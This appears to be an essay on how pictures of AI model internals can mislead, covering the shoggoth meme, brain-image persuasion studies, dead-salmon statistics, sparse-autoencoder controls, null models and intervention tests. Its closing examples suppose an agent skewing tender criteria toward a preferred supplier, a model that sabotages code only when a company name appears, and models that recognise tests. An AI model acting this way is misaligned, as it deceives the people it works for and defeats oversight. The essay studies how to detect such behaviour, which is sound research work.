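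The second claim is also ambiguous. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, Lambert distinguishes between training that conceals a stable agent, training that selects one of many characters the model can already play, and training that constructs a default character in a system with no single self. One LessWrong user suggested there might be masks all the way down. Gwern, another user, objected that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must do the acting. That must be true in some sense, but whatever does the acting need not have aims of its own.

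In the experiments on safety landscapes, brief training on harmful examples removed models' safety, in one case without damaging their other abilities. This fits the idea of a thin mask. However, training on harmful examples also teaches a model to be harmful, so it doesn't simply reveal what was underneath.

The steering experiments on the Assistant Axis moved models from their default character into other roles. These results fit better with the view that a character is selected than with the view that an agent is concealed. None of these experiments found a hidden agent with the same aims in every conversation, although they weren't designed to look for one. The drawing is also wrong about what RLHF changes. RLHF adjusts the model's own weights, so the creature on the right should have a somewhat different body as well as a mask.

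The drawing can't show how large that difference is, or how often and under what conditions the mask would slip. It would look the same for a model that misbehaves once in a million conversations as for one that misbehaves every day.

### Discussable ideas and premature ones

The shoggoth helped people discuss an idea that is hard to explain in technical terms. In March 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used @anthrupad's version to explain the stages of training in a series of posts viewed nearly 700,000 times. Goujon and Ricci collected 1,271 posts and 630 images that connect shoggoths with AI. They argue that the drawing is both a badge of membership and a teaching aid. It also corrects a stereotype by reminding people that a friendly chatbot may not be like the friendly person it leads them to imagine.

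The drawback of the drawing is that it gives people an interpretation before anyone has measured anything. Lambert describes how users came to treat lapses in a chatbot's persona as glimpses of what lay beneath. One of his examples is the discovery in 2023 of "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that make a model behave bizarrely. Someone with the drawing in mind sees the monster in this behaviour, but a plain malfunction would look the same. A viewer could misread a map of activations in the same way, by taking any point far from the assistant to be the monster without its mask.

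A gentler picture would have the same problem. If people knew AI mainly from the collage of mirrors, they might interpret a model's hostile answer as a reflection of human hostility and not look for a fault in its training.

### What happened to the persuasive brain image

Whatever it depicts, a picture may make any claim beside it more convincing, even if the picture adds no information. Psychologists have studied this with brain scans, which, like pictures of model internals, show coloured activity inside something that people don't understand well.

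In the first experiment in *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008), 156 students read short articles about invented studies. One article concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing maths both activate the temporal lobe, which doesn't follow. Students thought the reasoning in an article made more sense when it came with a brain image than with a bar graph or no picture. Bar graphs made the articles seem better written but didn't improve ratings of their reasoning, so even in this study not every picture was persuasive.

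In a second experiment, a brain image had a greater effect than an equally colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. This result was weaker and reached the usual threshold for significance only with a one-sided test. In the third, students read a real BBC article, *Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals*, and said whether they agreed that brain imaging could serve as a lie detector. Agreement was higher when the article included a brain image.

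In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the third experiment ten times because it had produced the largest effect. Their participants included students, members of the public and online workers. They then combined their results with the original data.

| Experiment | Participants | Brain image compared with | Standardised effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
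| McCabe and Castel, first | 156 | bar graph or no picture | 0.26 |
| McCabe and Castel, second | 128 | map of brain activity | 0.20 |
| McCabe and Castel, third | 108 | no picture | 0.40 |
| Michael and colleagues, ten repeats plus the original | 1,971 plus 108 | no picture | about 0.1 |

On the four-point agreement scale, the original difference was 0.26 points and the combined estimate was 0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. A typical reader would move from 2.77 to 2.84. In four of the ten repeats, agreement was slightly lower with the image. The last figure in the table is converted from the combined estimate at the same rate as in the original experiment.

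Written neuroscience had a clearer effect than brain images. Michael and colleagues also ran five experiments, with 797 people in total, on whether irrelevant neuroscience makes a bad explanation more satisfying. Combining these with the 2008 study that first reported the effect, they estimated that the added neuroscience raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the brain image accompanied an article that already contained neuroscience, and that text may have accounted for most of the persuasion. Cayce Hook and Martha Farah also found no special persuasive effect from the images. In an article by Munoz for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Farah calls the result reassuring.

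Some uninformative pictures do affect belief. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes experiments in which people more often judged a statement true when it came with a photograph of its subject. One statement was "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", although a photograph of macadamia nuts doesn't show what they are related to. Michael and colleagues suggest that a picture may make a claim more believable when people can connect the picture with something they know, because the claim then feels familiar, whereas a scan of the frontal lobes may mean no more to them than an ink blot.

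If that is right, a raw heatmap or a cloud of activations should do little to persuade people on its own. A drawing of a smiling robot might do more, because everyone recognises a smile.

### Recent experiments with explanations of AI

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how explanations affect people's opinions of AI systems. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared visual explanations, written rules and ordinary language. Total trust rose significantly with all three. With visual explanations, it rose slightly, from 60.2 to 62.8 points. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), visual explanations made a system seem more reliable but not significantly more accurate.

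In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people heatmaps, charts and similar visualisations, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26, both on five-point scales. The gain was largest among those with the least experience of such pictures, which suggests that the pictures alone had meant little to them. The study did not measure whether people actually understood.

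That difference matters because text can raise confidence without helping. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) added written explanations to forecasts of a household's energy use, with language models standing in for human judges. In one task, estimating how wrong a forecast was, the models were right 41.7 per cent of the time with the numbers alone and 39.2 per cent with the explanation as well. Across the five experiments, the explanations never improved accuracy but raised confidence, and placebo text that didn't match the forecast had much the same effect. These results are only indirect evidence about human readers, but the paper also cites research from 2025 in which people found placebo explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

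An explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they considered an AI system's advice on staff rotas. When the screen included an explanation, they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the rota they were supposed to judge. Their confidence and their acceptance of the advice didn't change significantly.

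None of these studies repeats the brain-image experiment for AI by giving people the same explanation with and without a redundant picture. Trust rose among people who saw Neural Transparency's sunburst chart, but the chart also gave them scores and labels they wouldn't otherwise have had, so the result doesn't show whether the picture itself raised trust.

On this evidence, a picture of a model's internals is unlikely to convince people merely because it is a picture. The words attached to it deserve more suspicion. Replacing a glowing heatmap with a plain table but keeping the label "honesty" would remove the less persuasive part. However, the brain-image experiments tested the effect of seeing one picture once, and most participants had little at stake. They provide no evidence about an image like the shoggoth, which people who work on AI have been sharing for nearly four years.

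## Tests that separate structure in the model from a story about it

A picture can look meaningful even when nothing in its subject matches the caption. In a famous example from neuroscience, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2009).

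The scanner measures blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity, in small blocks called voxels. Software tests each voxel for a difference between looking at photographs and resting. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so if noise passes the threshold once in 1,000 tests, it alone would make about 130 voxels look active. In the salmon, Bennett and colleagues found a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column. Both clusters disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests, even at much looser thresholds. About a quarter of the comparable studies that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008 had not used such a correction.

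Brain images usually leave out everything below the threshold, which makes the remaining clusters look isolated. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) recommends fading the weaker results instead. It shows four possible sets of results that look identical once the weak values are hidden, even though their full patterns are very different and one is probably just noise. Faint colour all over the salmon would presumably have made its cluster less remarkable. Attribution graphs carry a similar risk, because the software prunes weak links before anyone sees the diagram.

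### Sentiment in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar errors in research on neural networks. The researchers gave BERT, an older language model from Google, random weights, so it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and reduced each layer's activations to principal components. Then they drew a grid with a cell for each component in each layer, and coloured a cell if its component correlated with whether a review was favourable. Some components did, and a linear probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

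The coloured cells come from the same error as in the salmon study. One test in 20 passes the usual threshold by chance, and the researchers expect a correction for the number of tests to remove them. The probe, by contrast, succeeds because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. "Dreadful" and "delightful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with which opinion.

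A larger experiment compared the trained BERT with 100 random versions. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random versions, though the later layers came closer. Most of the probes' accuracy can therefore be achieved without training BERT, so a chart of accuracy by layer would give a misleading picture of where BERT represents sentiment.

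For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the middle layers of the trained model did do better than the random versions. To test for the locations of places, the researchers randomised the layers of a small model, Pythia-160m, but kept its learned word vectors. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and by the end of the network the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. Much of the apparent map of the world was therefore already in the word vectors, although the trained layers added something to it.

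### Why several explanations can fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The invented examples below concern a bar that shows how much flattery is active in a chatbot.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimation error | the result depends on the sample, the settings or the number of tests | the bar doubles in height when the researcher uses different example replies |
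| Misspecification | even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | flattery doesn't lie along one direction, so no single bar can track it |
| Non-identifiability | incompatible explanations fit equally well | a direction for enthusiasm predicts the same replies as the one for flattery |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | the number answers a different question from the caption | flattery is readable from the activations, but the caption states that the model is flattering the user |

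The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Standard statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks expose many mismatches. An explanation is identifiable only if the evidence fits it and rules out its rivals. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with than the other two problems, because more evidence of the same kind doesn't help.

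One source of the problem is underspecification, which means the data fit more than one explanation. If every flattering reply in a dataset is also long, a probe trained on it may detect length instead of flattery. Underspecification mainly affects methods that predict a property from activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Researchers can reduce the problem by allowing only simple explanations, or by collecting short flattering replies and long blunt ones.

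Overdetermination is a property of the network itself. It occurs when several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network receives an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A diagram with only *A* reproduces every output, and so does one with only *B*. Preferring the simpler diagram doesn't help choose between them, because they are equally simple.

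Interventions can distinguish between the diagrams. If *X* is 0 and a researcher sets *A* to 1, the output becomes 1, although the diagram with only *B* predicts 0. The same test on *B* rules out the diagram with only *A*, leaving only the diagram with both parts. Choosing between them was easy because the researcher knew where to intervene. In a large model, a backup mechanism may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will reveal it.

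### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The best-known dispute over random networks concerns sparse autoencoders, which supply the features in many diagrams. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on activations from the Pythia language models with autoencoders trained on activations from versions of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote short explanations for a sample of features, then judged from an explanation alone whether the tokens highlighted in a text really activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained one.

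In a further control that helps explain why, the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The autoencoders seem to have relied on each word having a consistent vector, which a random network preserves. The explanation scores also did not reflect a difference between the random and trained networks. Features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few at every layer, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract content.

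Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, argued that single-token features inflate the scores because an explanation like "activates on the word *file*" is easy to check. They pointed out that Anthropic had tested a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Its researchers found many single-token features in that model too, but could make little sense of the rest.

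An appendix to *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, compares a trained Pythia model of a billion weights with the same model before training. Automated explanations scored only slightly higher for the trained model. The gap was much larger in tests that used concepts people had labelled beforehand. In one such test, a classifier learns from biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it confuses profession with gender. Researchers then remove the features related to gender and measure how much better the classifier identifies professions. The improvement was much larger with features from the trained model.

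The reply is compatible with Heap and colleagues' result, because they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. A high average score for explanations is weak evidence, and other tests can provide stronger evidence.

Those other tests have limits too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. They fixed the directions of its features at random, kept the directions close to their random starting values, or fixed at random what would activate each feature. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test that used labelled concepts.

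Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 per cent, and nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. An autoencoder can therefore succeed, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that it has found the right features.

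Retraining provides another check. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. Many features had a close match in nearly every run, while a smaller group had one in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the autoencoders' ability to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions, while the unstable ones mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments.

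As a group, however, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. If a diagram has a box for an unstable feature, the region is real, but the way it is divided into features depends on the run.

### Comparing a finding with null models

A null model lacks the structure that a picture is supposed to show but otherwise resembles the real model as closely as possible. Suppose a map shows a model's honest and dishonest answers as two separate groups. The researchers first choose a number that expresses the finding, such as the gap between the groups divided by their width. They then create *B* networks with the same design but random weights, put the same answers through each, and make each map in the same way. Finally, they count how many random networks produce a gap at least as large as the real one:

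*p* = (1 + number of null results at least as strong) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 99 random networks match the finding, *p* = (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the real network. If the real network were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it would have a 4 per cent chance of ranking in the top four.

This protects against the error in the salmon study only if the researchers account for everything they tried. If they test 20 unrelated traits, none of which has structure, the chance that at least one gives a *p* of 0.05 or less is about 64 per cent. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by 20, to 0.0025. Since *p* cannot be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1), reaching that level requires at least 399 random networks.

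The meaning of a passed test depends on the null model used for comparison. Randomising every weight, as Adebayo and colleagues did for heatmaps, tests whether training matters at all. Keeping the word vectors but randomising the layers tests whether the trained layers add anything. Rotating the activations as a whole mixes the neurons together but preserves all distances and any information a linear probe can extract. Rotation would therefore be useful for testing a claim about single neurons but useless for testing one about a linear probe.

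Passing this test doesn't show that "honesty" is the right label. Trained networks differ from random ones in many ways, and the two groups might reflect the answers' fluency instead. A harder test would match the honest and dishonest answers for length, topic and wording. Passing also doesn't show that the model uses the difference between the groups.

### Hiding the real picture in a line-up

Some findings are easy to see but hard to reduce to a number. Statisticians can test these with a line-up, named after the police procedure. They make 19 null plots, place the real plot among them at random, and ask someone who has never seen it which of the 20 looks most different. If the real plot is no different from the null ones, the viewer has a 5 per cent chance of choosing it.

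More viewers give stronger evidence. If five people each see a separate line-up, the chance that three or more pick the real plot by luck is about 1 in 860. Each person needs a fresh set of null plots, because if they shared a set, one odd null plot could attract everybody's choice.

For the map of honest and dishonest answers, the null plots could keep the layout and shuffle the colours. Viewers who picked out the real map would then be seeing a match between colours and layout. Alternatively, the null plots could come from random networks, to test whether training produced the layout. All 20 plots need the same scale, colours and number of points, and the question to viewers shouldn't mention honesty.

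A viewer might still pick the real map for a reason unrelated to its caption, such as one stray point in a corner, so the researchers should ask viewers what stood out. A successful line-up also doesn't show how strong the structure is, because t-SNE can turn a slight tendency to cluster into clearly separated clusters that viewers would easily spot. If nobody picks the real map, the structure may still exist in a form this kind of map doesn't show.

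### Changing what the picture depicts

If a picture shows something the model uses, changing it should change the model's behaviour in the way the picture implies. Researchers should write down the prediction before they intervene. A bar labelled "honesty", for example, implies that raising the activation along its direction will make the model admit mistakes more often without affecting its arithmetic. Researchers should then steer the model by several amounts and compare the results with steering equally far in random directions, since any large push can disrupt a model. The rhyme experiment met much of this standard because replacing the planned word changed the line that led up to it.

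The prediction can fail even when the picture is right. If the model has a backup mechanism, suppressing the depicted one may change nothing. Researchers then need to suppress both, as in the network with parts *A* and *B*.

A successful intervention doesn't prove that the model normally works this way either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which changing activations produced the expected behaviour by switching on a pathway other than the one under study. Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well autoencoders could be used to change one fact about a subject without disturbing others, for instance to make a model place Paris in Japan while still treating its language as French. The autoencoders with random parts scored 0.73, and the fully trained ones 0.72. Features can therefore be useful for editing a model even if they aren't the units in which it computes.

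### Asking viewers to predict what the model will do

A picture should help people predict behaviour they haven't seen. To test this, researchers can show participants some of a model's past replies and ask what it will do with new prompts. One group also sees the picture, another sees a placebo picture made from shuffled data, and a third sees neither. The researchers then score the predictions against what the model does.

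If people predict correctly 60 per cent of the time without a picture, 61 per cent with the placebo and 72 per cent with the real picture, the real picture has supplied useful information. If the placebo group also reached 72 per cent, the gain would probably come from looking at the task more carefully. Scoring predictions against the picture's numbers, as Neural Transparency did with people's trait ratings, would show only whether viewers had learned to read the picture.

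A faithful picture won't necessarily help people predict what the model will do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes evidence that people can mentally simulate a system only if it has a handful of interacting parts, so a correct diagram with 200 boxes might help nobody. A simple but wrong picture can still improve predictions. The flattery chart that really measures exclamation marks would do so until the model flattered someone without using them. The new prompts should therefore include cases where the likely rival explanations predict different behaviour.

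### Discovered parts, useful models and missing categories

Researchers who accept all four tests can still disagree about what an explanation of a network is. Realists hold that training produces particular mechanisms that research can discover. They can point to features that reappear in nearly every run and carry most of the information needed for prediction, and to Cammarata's report that most neurons have one main role. Researchers can also record every activation in a network and repeat any intervention exactly, which they can't do with brains. Li and colleagues set a suitably demanding standard for one kind of discovery. By their standard, a network has learned a model of the world only if a simple function can recover the state of the world from its activations and no equally simple function can recover it from the input.

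The pragmatic view treats explanations as models and judges them by use. Several explanations can be accurate at once, just as a street map and a plan of the water pipes can both be accurate for the same town. The strongest form of this view requires more than usefulness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. Once they have made those choices, how well each explanation does is a fact about the network. A useful tool still needs comparison with null models, because a spurious explanation can also score well on a benchmark of usefulness.

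Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, question the vocabulary that the other two views tend to share. Probes and trait directions start from a human concept, so they will find the parts of a model that overlap with human concepts. Even human languages divide the world differently. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. A model might depend on distinctions for which people have no concept. Researchers could locate, measure and change a state that encodes such a distinction without being able to describe what it represents.

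Pierucci and colleagues argue partly from mathematics. Finite descriptions can be listed one after another, but no such list can include every way of dividing up a continuous space of activations, so some divisions must lack a description. This shows that indescribable distinctions are possible in an idealised model. Whether any trained model uses one is an empirical question, as they accept.

The three views lead to different reactions to the same evidence:

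| Observation | Realist | Pragmatist | Human categories are incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams using different methods find the same parts and label them alike | strong support | convenient, but not necessary | evidence about the overlap with human concepts only |
| Incompatible diagrams keep predicting equally well as interventions become more varied | the decisive intervention is still missing | report both, and use whichever suits the task | perhaps neither uses the right concepts |
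| A state reappears in every run and strongly affects behaviour, but all attempts to describe it fail | people will describe it eventually | acceptable if it helps with prediction and control | the central prediction |

In the results from Gerasimov and colleagues, the stable features fit realism, but the unstable ones fit pragmatism better because several sets of axes describe the same region about equally well. The unstable features are poor candidates for alien concepts, since each has little effect and many have simple descriptions. A better candidate would be a stable feature with a large effect that people and models repeatedly failed to describe. Even then, a realist could reasonably reply that nobody had found the right words yet.

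### A picture of context

Suppose an assistant reads a 40-sentence thread about a family trip and books a ground-floor room, and a heatmap highlights the sentence "My mother can't manage stairs". To test the heatmap against chance, researchers could shuffle its colours among the sentences 99 times, then check whether the real map predicts the effects of deleting sentences in new tests better than the shuffled maps do.

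A line-up works badly here because viewers would pick the real heatmap for highlighting a sentence that obviously matters to a person. They would also pick a map drawn by someone who had never run the model, if it highlighted the same sentence. For the test to work, the null maps would have to highlight sentences that look equally relevant.

Deleting the sentence and running the assistant again is more informative. Viewers could also predict what the assistant will do if the sentence changes to "My mother won't be coming". Pictures of context are the easiest to test because the claim and all the evidence concern one booking.

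### A picture of intent

Suppose an AI agent has to choose a furniture supplier for an office. A diagram shows a box labelled "Harwood wins the contract", which is active before the agent has compared the bids. An arrow leads from it to the agent's choice of criteria, which favour Harwood.

The same agent in 99 similar tenders where it has no reason to prefer any supplier would be a better comparison than a network with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. If the matching box is at least as active in 10 of those as in the original tender, *p* = 11/100 = 0.11, and the agent may only be representing a possible result. Diagrams from the same 99 tenders could supply the line-up.

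The researchers could then suppress the representation and see whether the agent chooses fairer criteria. Ward and colleagues' definition of intent suggests a further test, in which the researchers tell the agent that Harwood will get the contract whatever the agent recommends. If the agent had skewed the criteria to secure that outcome, it should now have no reason to do so. If it still prefers the same criteria, it may just value fast delivery. People who see the diagram should also be able to predict which criteria the agent will choose when Harwood is the slowest supplier but the cheapest.

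If the picture passed all these tests, it would be good evidence that the agent had intended this outcome in tenders of this kind, but it wouldn't show that the agent would cheat to achieve it.

### A picture of alignment

The last example is a map that places a new model's point inside a green region labelled "aligned". Random networks are no use as a comparison, since they produce gibberish and have no behaviour to judge. Researchers would need models deliberately trained to misbehave. If the new model's point lies far from all of those, the model doesn't resemble the known bad examples, but it could be misaligned in a way that nobody has built yet. The same limit applies to a line-up in which 19 maps come from misbehaving models.

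If steering the model out of the green region made it misbehave, that would show that the axis affects behaviour, but not that every model in the region behaves well. Viewers might also use the map to predict which of two models will cheat on a set of new tasks, but success would show only that the map works for tasks of that kind.

Two models could behave identically except that one sabotages code when a particular company's name appears in the prompt. On prompts without the name, their activations could be practically the same, so every picture made from those prompts would be the same too. Someone would have to include the name in a prompt to tell the models apart, however good the drawing or careful the viewer.

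Evidence about alignment therefore has to come from many situations, and the numbers are demanding. If a model violates its standard of conduct in a fraction *q* of situations, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a model fails in a fraction *q* = 0.01 of situations, the chance that *n* = 300 independent trials are all clean is about 0.05. Three hundred clean trials are therefore reasonable evidence that the model fails less than once in a hundred situations. Equally strong evidence that it fails less than once in a million would take about three million clean trials. Even then, a model that handled ten million conversations a day could fail up to ten times a day.

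The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. They don't if the model can recognise tests, or if new users, tools and instructions create situations that weren't in the sample.

Pictures of internals could help researchers find misconduct sooner. If a reading tends to rise before misconduct, they can start by testing the situations where it is highest. To conclude anything from a low reading, they would also need to know how often misconduct occurs without a rise. They can measure that only on misconduct they have already found by other means, and the cases they haven't found may be the ones where the reading stays low.
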